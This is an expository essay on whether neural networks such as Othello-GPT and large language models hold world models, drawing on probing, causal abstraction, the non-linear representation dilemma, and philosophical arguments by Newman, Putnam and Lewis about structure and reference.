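Vafa and colleagues favor tests of transfer over linear probes because linear probes can't show what a network relies on and their results can depend on how the researcher labels the state. In Othello, for example, the result can depend on whether the labels are "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because its result depends only on which inputs share a state. It also resembles how people use these networks, by adapting them to new tasks.

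The main objection is that fine-tuning is itself a learning process and may fail to use a representation that exists. Park (2026) found such a case in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park trained transformers on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The networks received only code numbers for the cities, yet the network trained on all seven tasks developed a recognisable world map in its activations.

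Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After training on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks. After training on distances, it could answer distance questions about them but did no better on the other tasks. A linear probe fitted only to the original cities located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large when fine-tuning had included distances as when it hadn't. A network trained with the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the errors. Fine-tuning on distances had apparently taught the network about the new cities without using its map. Park's experiment shows that this can happen, but it used new places and familiar tasks, whereas the inductive bias probe uses new tasks, so it doesn't show that the same thing happened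 with the planets or in Othello.

The problem also occurs without fine-tuning. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that language models can encode a new structure described in their prompt and still struggle to use it in simple tasks that depend on it.

A network may fail to transfer because it lacks the representation, because the new training doesn't draw on the representation it has, or because that representation becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. Whatever the cause, the failure is direct evidence against the claim that the network applies its board or map to new tasks. It is only weak evidence against the claim that the network has a map and uses it for the task it was trained on, and an edit like the one that moved the taxi can outweigh it. Li and colleagues define a world model by a network's internals rather than its behaviour,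 so on their definition a network could fail every transfer test and still have a world model.

Editing the network's activations after fine-tuning could help separate these explanations. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes Othello-GPT to predict which colour has more discs, and it does badly. The researcher then edits its activations to flip a disc's colour. If its predictions of legal moves change as they should but its prediction of the majority colour doesn't, the network still represents the board but isn't using that representation for the new task.

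## What conditions must an activation meet to count as a representation?

A network may predict orbits almost perfectly but be unable to compute the force behind them. Whether it represents that force depends on what "represent" requires. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to replace loose use of the word with conditions researchers can check.

### Two routes from the world to a model

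Li and colleagues' 2025 definition of a world model covers only the current state of the world, so a network can meet it without simulating what would happen if something changed. The table sets out the parts of the definition, with Lyon as the example.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | France, its cities and the people who write about them |
| α | observation function, from world to data | someone types the name of a city |
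| X | input | "Lyon" |
| f₁ | the network's earlier layers | layers 1 to 16 |
| Z | activations | the activation after layer 16 |
| f₂ | the remaining layers | layers 17 to 32 |
| Y | output | probabilities for the next token |
| M | model space | pairs of latitude and longitude |
| φ₁ | modelling function, from W to M | looking a city up in an atlas |
| g | probe, from Z to M | a weighted sum for each coordinate |

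The activations contain a world model if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. In other words, two routes from the world to the coordinates must agree. On the direct route, someone looks Lyon up and gets 46° north, 5° east. On the route through the network, someone types the name, the earlier layers turn it into an activation, and the probe turns the activation into coordinates. The answers have to match for places in general, though only approximately, and how close they must be depends on context.

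Without further restrictions, every network would pass, because you could apply any function to its activations and call the results the model. Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. The class for g is usually the linear functions. For φ₁, Li and colleagues suggest functions that people can understand, but admit that this class is vague.

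Perfect behaviour isn't enough to satisfy the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a stored list, but Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local

Some world models that fit the definition are of little interest, so Li and colleagues introduce further terms to exclude them. The *learned* condition requires that no function as simple as the probe can recover the model from the input. The planet seen from the side fails this condition. When inputs and activations differ greatly in size, it is hard to compare functions on them fairly, so a researcher can replace the earlier layers with a random function and check whether a probe still succeeds.

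A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover it from the output. If a network were trained to rate reviews as favourable or unfavourable, finding the rating in a late layer would not be surprising, because the network has to produce the rating to do its task.

The *causal* condition excludes models that the network doesn't use. An activation could have two halves, with the coordinates in one half while the later layers read only the other. To rule this out, choose some aspect A of the output, and let h be the function that extracts it. The world model is causal if there is a function φ₂ from M to A such that

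h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

In Othello, A could be the set of moves the network treats as legal, and φ₂ the rules of the game. Reading the board with a probe and applying the rules should then give the same moves as letting the network finish its computation. If M determines the entire output, the model is also causally complete. Li and colleagues don't expect to find a complete model in a system like ChatGPT.

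This equation could hold for every real input even if the network ignored the model. If the model is in one half of the activation, the network computes its moves from the other half, and the two halves always change together, then moves derived from the model will match the network's moves. One half changes without the other only in activations that no input produces, so Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on those activations too. This is hard to reconcile with Grant and colleagues' advice to keep edits close to natural activations.

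A *local* world model holds only for some inputs. This weaker definition lets researchers report a result about one kind of prompt without claiming that it holds for all text. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have at most local world models. Experiments on spatial reasoning in Qwen2.5 fit this view. An and colleagues conclude that the model builds spatial structure when a task's wording and format make it accessible, but that the structure neither persists nor carries over between tasks.

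### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turns each into an experiment. A pattern of activations, meaning the activations for all the inputs of some task, represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
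2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activation for an input could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. The measure of information is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The entropy H(Z) is the average surprise, in bits, at learning the value of Z. H(Z | h) is the average surprise that remains once you know the activation h. A probe's average loss can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so the activation carries at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. Suppose half the places on a list lie north of the equator, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For each place, a probe gives one hemisphere a probability of 90%, and that hemisphere is the right one nine times out of ten. The probe's average loss is 0.47 bits, so the activations carry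 at least 0.53 bits about the hemisphere.

To test whether the model uses an activation's information about Z, the researcher edits the activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about Z, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the model uses this information, its output should get worse in the way expected from losing it. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has changed the tense and left the grammatical number intact.

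To illustrate a test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, this supports the explanation that it had misrepresented the word as a verb.

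### A map of Toronto

Yetman gives four conditions under which an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z:

1. Information: R carries information about z.
2. Exploitability: S can exploit that information.
3. Behaviour: exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z.
4. Role: R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman holds that the four conditions are together sufficient, and takes no position on whether each is necessary. The information condition uses the same formula as Harding's and requires only that the mutual information I(R, z) be above zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so the other conditions are needed to determine whether R represents z or z represents R.

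Yetman illustrates the conditions with a paper map of Toronto. If you could only use the map to soak up spilled milk, you couldn't exploit its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but nothing you do while navigating relates to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink supply. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in conditions. A driver who always turns right may happen to reach the school, but a single blocked road could make the rule fail.

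On Harding's account, an activation represents something relative to one task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city, not just one trip. Yetman's account is therefore more general, and closer to the tests of transfer that Vafa and colleagues favour.

The weak point in Yetman's account is its test for exploitability. Yetman treats a small probe's success as sufficient, because the more capable network should be able to use any information that the probe can. But the network also needs some later computation that can reach the information. Baker and colleagues discuss this requirement as "availability": one area of a system can't use information held in another area if that information can't influence it. In the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network, probes read the board almost perfectly, yet edits to the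 activations had no apparent effect on the moves.

### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Information alone can't explain the failures. Baker and colleagues compare someone with normal sight to someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer may reach left for an object on the right, although both people's visual systems carry the same amount of information about where things are. Likewise, if a network's map had east and west swapped, a linear probe would learn weights with the opposite sign, and R² would be the same.

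Yetman argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error needn't be among the conditions. If you have an accurate map of Toronto but always line up its compass rose the wrong way round, you will reliably get lost, though the map contains no error. A map that gets everything except the highways wrong will still serve a driver who stays on them.

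Yetman's examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but Harding can accept that. Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and Harding treats misrepresentation as just one source of failure. An accurate map that its owner misuses could still have been inaccurate. The examples rely on that possibility, since Yetman describes one map as accurate and the other as mostly wrong.

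They are more of a problem for Harding's experiment. Suppose that a network's later layers always treat east as west, and that a probe reads Lyon's longitude from an activation as 5° west. The later layers treat this as 5° east, which is correct, so "correcting" the activation would make the output worse. Harding can reply that what an activation represents depends on how the rest of the system normally responds to it, so this activation already represents 5° east and the probe's label is wrong. That seems right for networks. A compass rose shows which way is north on a printed map however the owner uses the map, but nothing comparable labels an activation.

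It can also be unclear whether a network has made an error at all. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that judges whether two inputs are the same and gets one pair wrong. We could say that the network represents sameness and misrepresents that pair, or that it checks whether the inputs are either the same or that particular pair. The second description fits the network better, and under it the network made no error. We can therefore call the answer a misrepresentation only if we prefer the first, simpler description even though it fits less well. The paper suggests that this may be reasonable if the simpler description predicts better, or if a larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves present the same choice. Its training data contained only legal moves, which is a good reason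 to count the illegal ones as errors.

### Cities, boards and orbits

The next table applies the conditions to the coordinates of cities in language models, the board in Othello-GPT, and the sun's force on a planet in the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained. "Untested" includes cases where existing tests are too ambiguous to show whether a condition is met.

| Condition | City coordinates | Othello board | Force on a planet |
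|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: the two routes agree | Met | Met | Untested |
| Li and colleagues: learned | Met | Met | Untested |
| Li and colleagues: emergent | Not met | Met | Untested |
| Li and colleagues: causal | Untested | Met | Untested |
| Li and colleagues: more than local | Untested | Met | Untested |
| Harding: information | Met | Met | Untested |
| Harding: use | Untested | Met | Untested |
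| Harding: misrepresentation | Untested | Met | Untested |
| Yetman: information | Met | Met | Met |
| Yetman: exploitability | Met | Met | Untested |
| Yetman: behaviour | Untested | Met | Not met |
| Yetman: role | Untested | Met | Untested |

It is hard to decide whether the geography of cities in a model's activations counts as learned. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would take more work to show that the geography Gurnee and Tegmark found was learned. Later results give some evidence that it was. Llama-2's input is only a name, and a linear function of the name's spelling predicts location much less well than a probe on the activations does, so the layers must add something. The case is weaker if we treat the whole training text as the input, because fixed vectors learned from text come much closer to the probe's accuracy.

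City coordinates fail to be "emergent" for a technical reason. Llama-2 computes its output from tens of thousands of weighted sums of the last activation, one for each possible token. There are several times as many sums as entries in the activation, so a linear function of the sums can generally recover the activation and anything a linear probe could read from it. Location is still decodable in the late layers, so it is decodable from these sums too. Almost any property that is still decodable in those layers would fail in the same way, which suggests that the condition needs a narrower class of functions. Othello-GPT, by contrast, scores only 60 possible moves, and different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a perfect output wouldn't determine the board.

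The entries for use and causation in cities are marked untested because the edits to GPT-Neo in *More than Correlation* are ambiguous. General damage to the activations might explain the effects of those edits.

The edits are the main evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a probe could succeed even if the network stored only the list of moves, because the probe itself could learn the rules and compute the board. The edits that produced unreachable boards count strongly against this explanation, because no list of moves leads to those boards.

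The Othello board meets the misrepresentation criterion on a loose reading, but the experiments didn't test it on a stricter one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) paraphrases the criterion as requiring that an intervention can predictably make the model more likely to mistake an input for one that has the property. Flipping a disc does this. Harding's own experiment would start from one of the network's illegal moves, correct the board in the activation, and check whether the network then makes a legal move. The Othello experiments changed the board in the activation to differ from the real game, so they didn't test whether correcting it would fix the network's own mistakes.

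The "behaviour" entry for Othello is also generous. Yetman judges that Othello-GPT meets all four conditions, and the evidence is strong for legal moves. But the evidence is mixed if a representation of the board should help explain behaviour on every task that involves the board. Training on Othello helped Vafa and colleagues' transformer learn which colour had more discs, but didn't make it treat move sequences more alike when they led to the same board.

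Force meets Yetman's information condition without a probe. The network could hardly predict a planet's next position so accurately without information about its current one, and the force depends on the planet's distance from the sun. Harding's version requires a successful probe, and the probes that found force were fitted to other networks, which Liu and colleagues had trained. Even a successful probe might not show that the force was learned. Rearranging the formula for continuing an orbit gives

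a(r_{t−1}) ≈ (r_t − 2r_{t−1} + r_{t−2}) / Δt²

so the acceleration one step ago is close to a weighted sum of three positions in the input.

The "behaviour" condition isn't met for force, because the network's force predictions after fine-tuning implied a nonsensical law. The network's very accurate orbit predictions don't show that information about force made them possible, even if predicting orbits counts as behaviour related to force, because the network could continue an ellipse without computing any force.

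### Does every step in the computation represent something?

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation between a network's input and its output. Yetman quotes the philosopher Ramsey, who complained in 2017 that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If the word means only this, the claim that a network represents Lyon's location means little more than that the network does some processing between receiving the name and giving the answer.

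The conditions exclude many such intermediaries by requiring an activation's effects to match the information it carries. For example, transformers rescale their activations at every layer. Setting the scale to zero would ruin almost any answer, so the scale is causally relevant. But the damage wouldn't be specific to location, and the edit would also change the outputs of probes for other properties, which Harding's test doesn't allow.

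An intermediary that carries information about two related properties is harder to exclude. A label for France carries information about latitude, and changing it could shift a model's estimates of distance in roughly the right direction. To show that an activation represents latitude, a researcher would have to change the latitude but not the country, for instance by moving Lyon to Lille's latitude. Harding accepts that if no edit can separate two properties, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the activation represents.

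## Can the same activations be matched to many different contents?

To give Lyon the latitude of Lille in a network's activations without changing its country, a researcher first has to find the part of the activations that holds latitude. Researchers usually do this by fitting a function to the activations, and a more flexible function can find more variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a function with no limits on its flexibility can find almost any set of variables that could be used to do the network's task, whatever the network actually computes. Philosophers faced a similar problem in the 1920s, when they asked how much we know about the world if we know only its structure.

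### When a network counts as running an algorithm

Here, an algorithm is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) tests whether a network runs a particular algorithm by pairing each variable with part of the network's activations and intervening on both. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a variable and changing its paired activations always have matching effects.

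Their example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Suppose we think it first computes s = x + y and then adds z. We run it on (4, 5, 9) and save the part of the activation that supposedly holds s. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace that part with the saved one. If we are right, the network should output

(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

If the part holds y + z, the output will be 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. The hypothesis about s passes if its predictions are correct for every pair of inputs. Activations that the network never uses would fail this test, even if a probe could read x + y from them.

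Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers use an alignment map to transform the activations before swapping parts of them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, describes a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. No group of units behaved like the variable "the first pair matches", but rotating the activations to express them along new axes was enough to reveal it.

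Most work of this kind uses linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps.

### A map that contains the answers

Suppose we permit every map that gives different activations different descriptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

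- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network clearly prefer it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own entry, in the right order, with an entry to spare in each layer.
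- The network solves the task.

The second assumption has been proved to hold almost surely for transformers with random parameters, if we ignore rounding.

We can illustrate the proof with the adding network, which has 1,000 possible inputs. Suppose its activation has two entries, and the map replaces both with a code number for the input. The activation for (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and the one for (4, 5, 9) becomes (459, 459). We pair the first entry with s. That entry determines s, since we can compute 4 + 5 = 9 from 459.

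Now we swap the first entry, which gives (459, 123). No input produces this list, so we can choose which activation the map turns it back into. The algorithm's answer here is 12, so we choose an activation that makes the later layers output 12. Such an activation exists by the third assumption, and tiny changes to it leave the output the same, so there are infinitely many. We do this for all 999,000 mixed lists, using a different activation for each. Every intervention then has the predicted effect.

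We can match the same network to the algorithm that adds y and z first by keeping the codes and turning (459, 123) back into an activation that makes the network output 15. Both algorithms now pass perfectly. This agreement is no evidence of how the network adds, because we put the answers into the map.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare entries to carry the codes forward. It requires the inputs to be countable because even an infinite list of inputs cannot use up the available activations, since there are more real numbers than counting numbers.

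The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" holds only under certain conditions. The algorithm has to give the same answers as the network, so the adding network can't be matched to an algorithm that multiplies. The network also has to preserve all the information in its input. If it kept only x + y and z, no map could recover y + z, so the network couldn't be matched to the rival algorithm.

Keeping edited activations close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues recommend, wouldn't be enough to block the construction. The map could turn (459, 123) into an activation almost identical to the one for (4, 5, 3), which has the right value of s and the right answer. Their method blocks the construction by using linear maps.

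### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore fitted maps of varying flexibility to real networks and measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The first test used a small three-layer network trained to compare pairs of objects. With rotations as the map, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With a nonlinear map, a ten-layer network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network.

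The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives the other something, such as "Anna and Tom found a map. Tom gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models ever learned the task, but a nonlinear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

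The theorem doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map probably learned the task itself, much as flexible probes can learn random labels. An untrained transformer preserves the sentence in its activations, and a map with eight layers can compute from them who gave what to whom.

The required flexibility fell as training went on. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a linear map came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own success at the task. This suggests that the trained model was performing computation that the map had to perform earlier in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's score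 on the task, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

Two of their attempts failed. For the task with pairs of objects, they tried an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. Its score stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the nonlinear map was too small. In the language task, a map fitted on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names.

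### Four towns around a lake

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, not its intrinsic qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about that world.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots don't resemble people.

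The objection is that any collection with enough members has whatever structure we choose. In the logic that Russell used, a relation is a set of pairs, so we can always write down a set that produces the required pattern. If we say only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we are therefore saying only how many things there are.

The four vectors worked out earlier for places A, B, C and D on a ring show what this means for activations. The dot product is 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposite places. Suppose that a network holds these vectors, and that there are four towns on the shore of a round lake: Norton in the north, Easton in the east, Sutton in the south and Weston in the west. Here are three ways to match vectors to towns:

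| Vector | Plain matching | Quarter turn | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Norton | Easton | Norton |
| B | Easton | Sutton | Sutton |
| C | Sutton | Weston | Easton |
| D | Weston | Norton | Weston |

The network is the same in all three columns, including the lengths, angles and dot products of its vectors, but vector A is about Norton in two columns and about Easton in the third. Eight of the 24 possible matchings, including the plain matching and the quarter turn, pair neighbouring vectors with neighbouring towns, so the vectors are equally accurate as a map of distances under all eight.

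The scrambled matching gives a bad map of distances, but nothing in the vectors determines that a dot product stands for nearness. The pairs with the higher dot product are now Norton and Sutton, Sutton and Easton, Easton and Weston, and Weston and Norton. If ferries run between exactly those pairs, the vectors map the ferry routes perfectly. If there are no ferries, we can still define a relation that holds for only those pairs.

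Newman argues that excluding made-up relations would not solve the problem, because genuine relations with the required pattern are also easy to find, though they may be trivial, such as having names that begin with letters from different alphabets. He also thinks we can't require the relations to be "important", because if we know only which things two relations connect, we have no basis for calling one more important than the other.

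Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the argument. On the first, structural knowledge is only knowledge of how many things there are. On the second, we know how the things are related, but not which things they are. The scrambled matching illustrates the first reading, and the quarter turn illustrates the second. The second is the more realistic worry for networks, because researchers who probe for latitude have already chosen the relation that interests them.

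Real towns also don't lie in neat circles. If the four towns were irregularly spaced, only one matching might fit, provided we knew that the vectors were about these towns and that dot products stood for nearness. But we would have to learn both facts from something other than the vectors.

### Changing what every word refers to

Further facts about the towns might seem to settle which town a vector is about. Suppose Norton is the only town with a cathedral, and the network has learned this from text. Vector A is associated with the cathedral, so on this argument it must be about Norton.

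In work published between 1977 and 1981, the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed an argument that undermines this reasoning. As PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains, its easiest version reassigns the objects that words apply to, so that "cat" might apply to cherries. It then reinterprets all the other words to compensate.

For the towns, let each name refer to the next town clockwise, so that "Norton" refers to Easton. Let "has a cathedral" mean "is one town clockwise from a town with a cathedral". The sentence "Norton has a cathedral" is still true, because Easton is one town clockwise from Norton. In general, let π be any reassignment of objects. If the name of a now refers to π(a), and a predicate that used to apply to the set P now applies to π(P), then

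π(a) is in π(P) exactly when a is in P

The same goes for relations such as distance. Every sentence keeps its truth value. A network trained on the text would receive the same words under either interpretation and end up with the same activations.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, generalises the point: almost any world can make almost any theory true, if the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. He credits Newman with anticipating the argument. Putnam used it to argue that an ideal theory of the world cannot be false. Lewis finds that conclusion incredible, and infers that something besides the truth of our sentences must constrain what our words refer to.

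Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem about networks as a stronger form of later arguments, by Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, that simple definitions of computation let physical systems implement computations too easily. The theorem is less closely related to Newman's argument and to Putnam's reassignment of words. In all three, a match exists whatever the facts, because nothing limits the relation or function that does the matching. But the theorem keeps the inputs and outputs fixed and varies the algorithm between them, while Putnam's reassignment can keep the algorithm and change what everything is about, including the inputs and outputs. A restriction that blocks the theorem's result may therefore do nothing to fix what the representations refer to.

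### Restricting the map

The theorem no longer applies if the maps must be linear. Fixing a linear map on a few activations fixes it on all the others, so we can't send each of 999,000 mixed lists wherever we like. Apart from the theorem, linear maps are preferable because the next layer of a network typically starts by taking weighted sums of the activation, so the network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

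Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose code is clearly nonlinear, although they knew of no variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. If a linear search fails, the variable may be absent, stored nonlinearly or badly labelled, as the discs in Othello were until researchers tried "mine" and "yours". Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a search limited to linear maps may miss variables the network does store, while an unrestricted search can find variables that aren't there.

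Linearity is also a weak restriction when there are few examples. Even the scrambled map of the four towns passes. If Easton's east–west position is 1, Weston's is −1 and the other two are at 0, a linear probe can recover these positions as

−0.79 × cosine + 0.79 × sine + 2.24 × alternating

where the three terms are the coordinates of the vectors. For vector C, which the scrambled matching assigns to Easton, this gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. Four points in three dimensions can be fitted to any four values in this way. With thousands of places a probe would run out of weights, and a random scrambling would give it nothing to go on for places it hadn't seen.

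Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalize their complexity. This fits the finding that simpler maps suffice as training proceeds, and it would count an eight-layer map of an untrained model as poor evidence. But setting the penalty requires trading accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do that, and they note that researchers never settled the same question about probes. A penalty makes the problem one of degree rather than all-or-nothing, but the arbitrary choice is then how to measure complexity instead of which map to use.

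### Testing the match on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction without forbidding complicated maps. They accept that the theorem implies that, with unrestricted maps, a network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They still find the definition useful because, for any change to the algorithm's variables, the map supplies a change to the network that has the predicted effect. Each match does give this control, but a list of activations sorted by the answers they produce would give the same control over the adding network.

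Their stronger point is that a true claim about implementation may explain very little. A good explanation should account for the behaviour we have already recorded and also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way when the pictures show shapes or faces. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, the ability should extend to arrows pointing up and down. If it doesn't, we were wrong to think the child had a general representation of sameness.

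This requirement rules out the trivial matches that the theorem allows. The map built for the adding network is a table of answers, so it doesn't cover any input that isn't in the table. The experiment with names suggests that the requirement also works in practice if the new inputs are different enough. The flexible maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed them.

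It does not rule out the quarter turn. If we add a fifth and a sixth town to the lake, the turned matching can extend to them by the same rule, with every name shifted one town clockwise. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't claim otherwise. They assume that a network's inputs and outputs already have contents, and explain how the variables in between get theirs.

### Natural properties and links to the world

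Lewis's solution is that some things and properties are better candidates for reference than others. We can refer to a single object made up of the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe, but it is a poorer candidate than the sparrow alone because its boundaries match the real divisions in nature less well. For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making its sentences true and giving its words natural referents. Having a cathedral is a more natural property than being one town clockwise from a cathedral, so the plain interpretation is the correct one.

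This answers much of Putnam's argument, if we accept that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Newman would presumably have objected that this brings back his "important" relations. Lewis can reply that we discover through physics which properties are most natural, rather than inventing the distinction.

However, naturalness can't decide between equally natural candidates. If the network knows only the distances around the round lake, Norton is no more natural a referent for vector A than Easton is. Naturalness can also favour the wrong candidate, as with the network trained on books about an invented country laid out exactly like France. Real cities are excellent referents, and the sentences would be true of them, so this standard alone would make the network's activations about Lyon. Lewis would avoid that by also requiring descriptions of causes to be true, such as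 a statement of where the writers got their information.

We can exclude both mistakes more directly by appealing to links between the activations and things outside the network, such as the causal route from a town through the people who wrote about it. Putnam objected to proposals like this that a theory of such links is just more theory, whose words can be reinterpreted like any others. Lewis replied that reference must actually follow the links, which is different from requiring a sentence about them to come out true. In the case of a language model, Putnam's reassignment could reinterpret a sentence added to the training text about how Lyon got its name, but it couldn't change who had visited Lyon and written about it.

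## What could tie an activation to real places rather than to words?

A language model's activations are connected to the city of Lyon only through what people have written about it. A structural match between the activations and real places can't by itself single out Lyon, so if the activations do refer to the city, their connection to it through writing has to be part of the reason.

Philosophers developed most of their theories of content for animals, where the chain from a place to its representation is shorter than in a network trained on text. A rat's brain, for example, contains *place cells*, neurons that each respond mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. A theory of content should explain why such a cell's activity represents that place and what would make the representation wrong.

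### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to manage small talk but to fail when someone asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut.

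That prediction has not held up for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models could already give plausible answers to such questions, so they change the story and suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. No failure then reveals the octopus, and we still have to decide whether "coconut" in its messages is about coconuts.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the signals, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. Perhaps it could work out that the signals concern hard, round objects that fall from tall ones. But a description can fit the wrong thing or nothing at all. If the cable carried a serialised novel, the octopus could form equally good hypotheses about islands that don't exist.

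### Inheriting a word's reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think the octopus argument is wrong about where reference comes from. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it after reading one short, mistaken article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

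Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel and would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that "Peano" in Luke's message refers to Peano because Luke learned the name from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano.

This view is called *externalism*, because it holds that facts outside a speaker's head determine what the speaker's words refer to. Putnam argued for it by imagining a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, because those are the liquids that people have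 been using it for. Putnam also pointed out that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. Such a speaker relies on experts who can tell the trees apart.

If the same holds for language models, the history of each "Lyon" in their training text determines what it refers to, whether or not the models have access to that history. This would distinguish a model trained on ordinary text from one trained on books about an invented country with the same layout as France, even if their activations were identical.

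Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the relevant speech community. They take its fluent use of language as some initial reason to think it does, but they don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. Membership might also require the ability to draw the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but these rely on connections between words, which language models are best placed to learn. A speaker need not intend to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke's message refers to Peano without meeting that condition.

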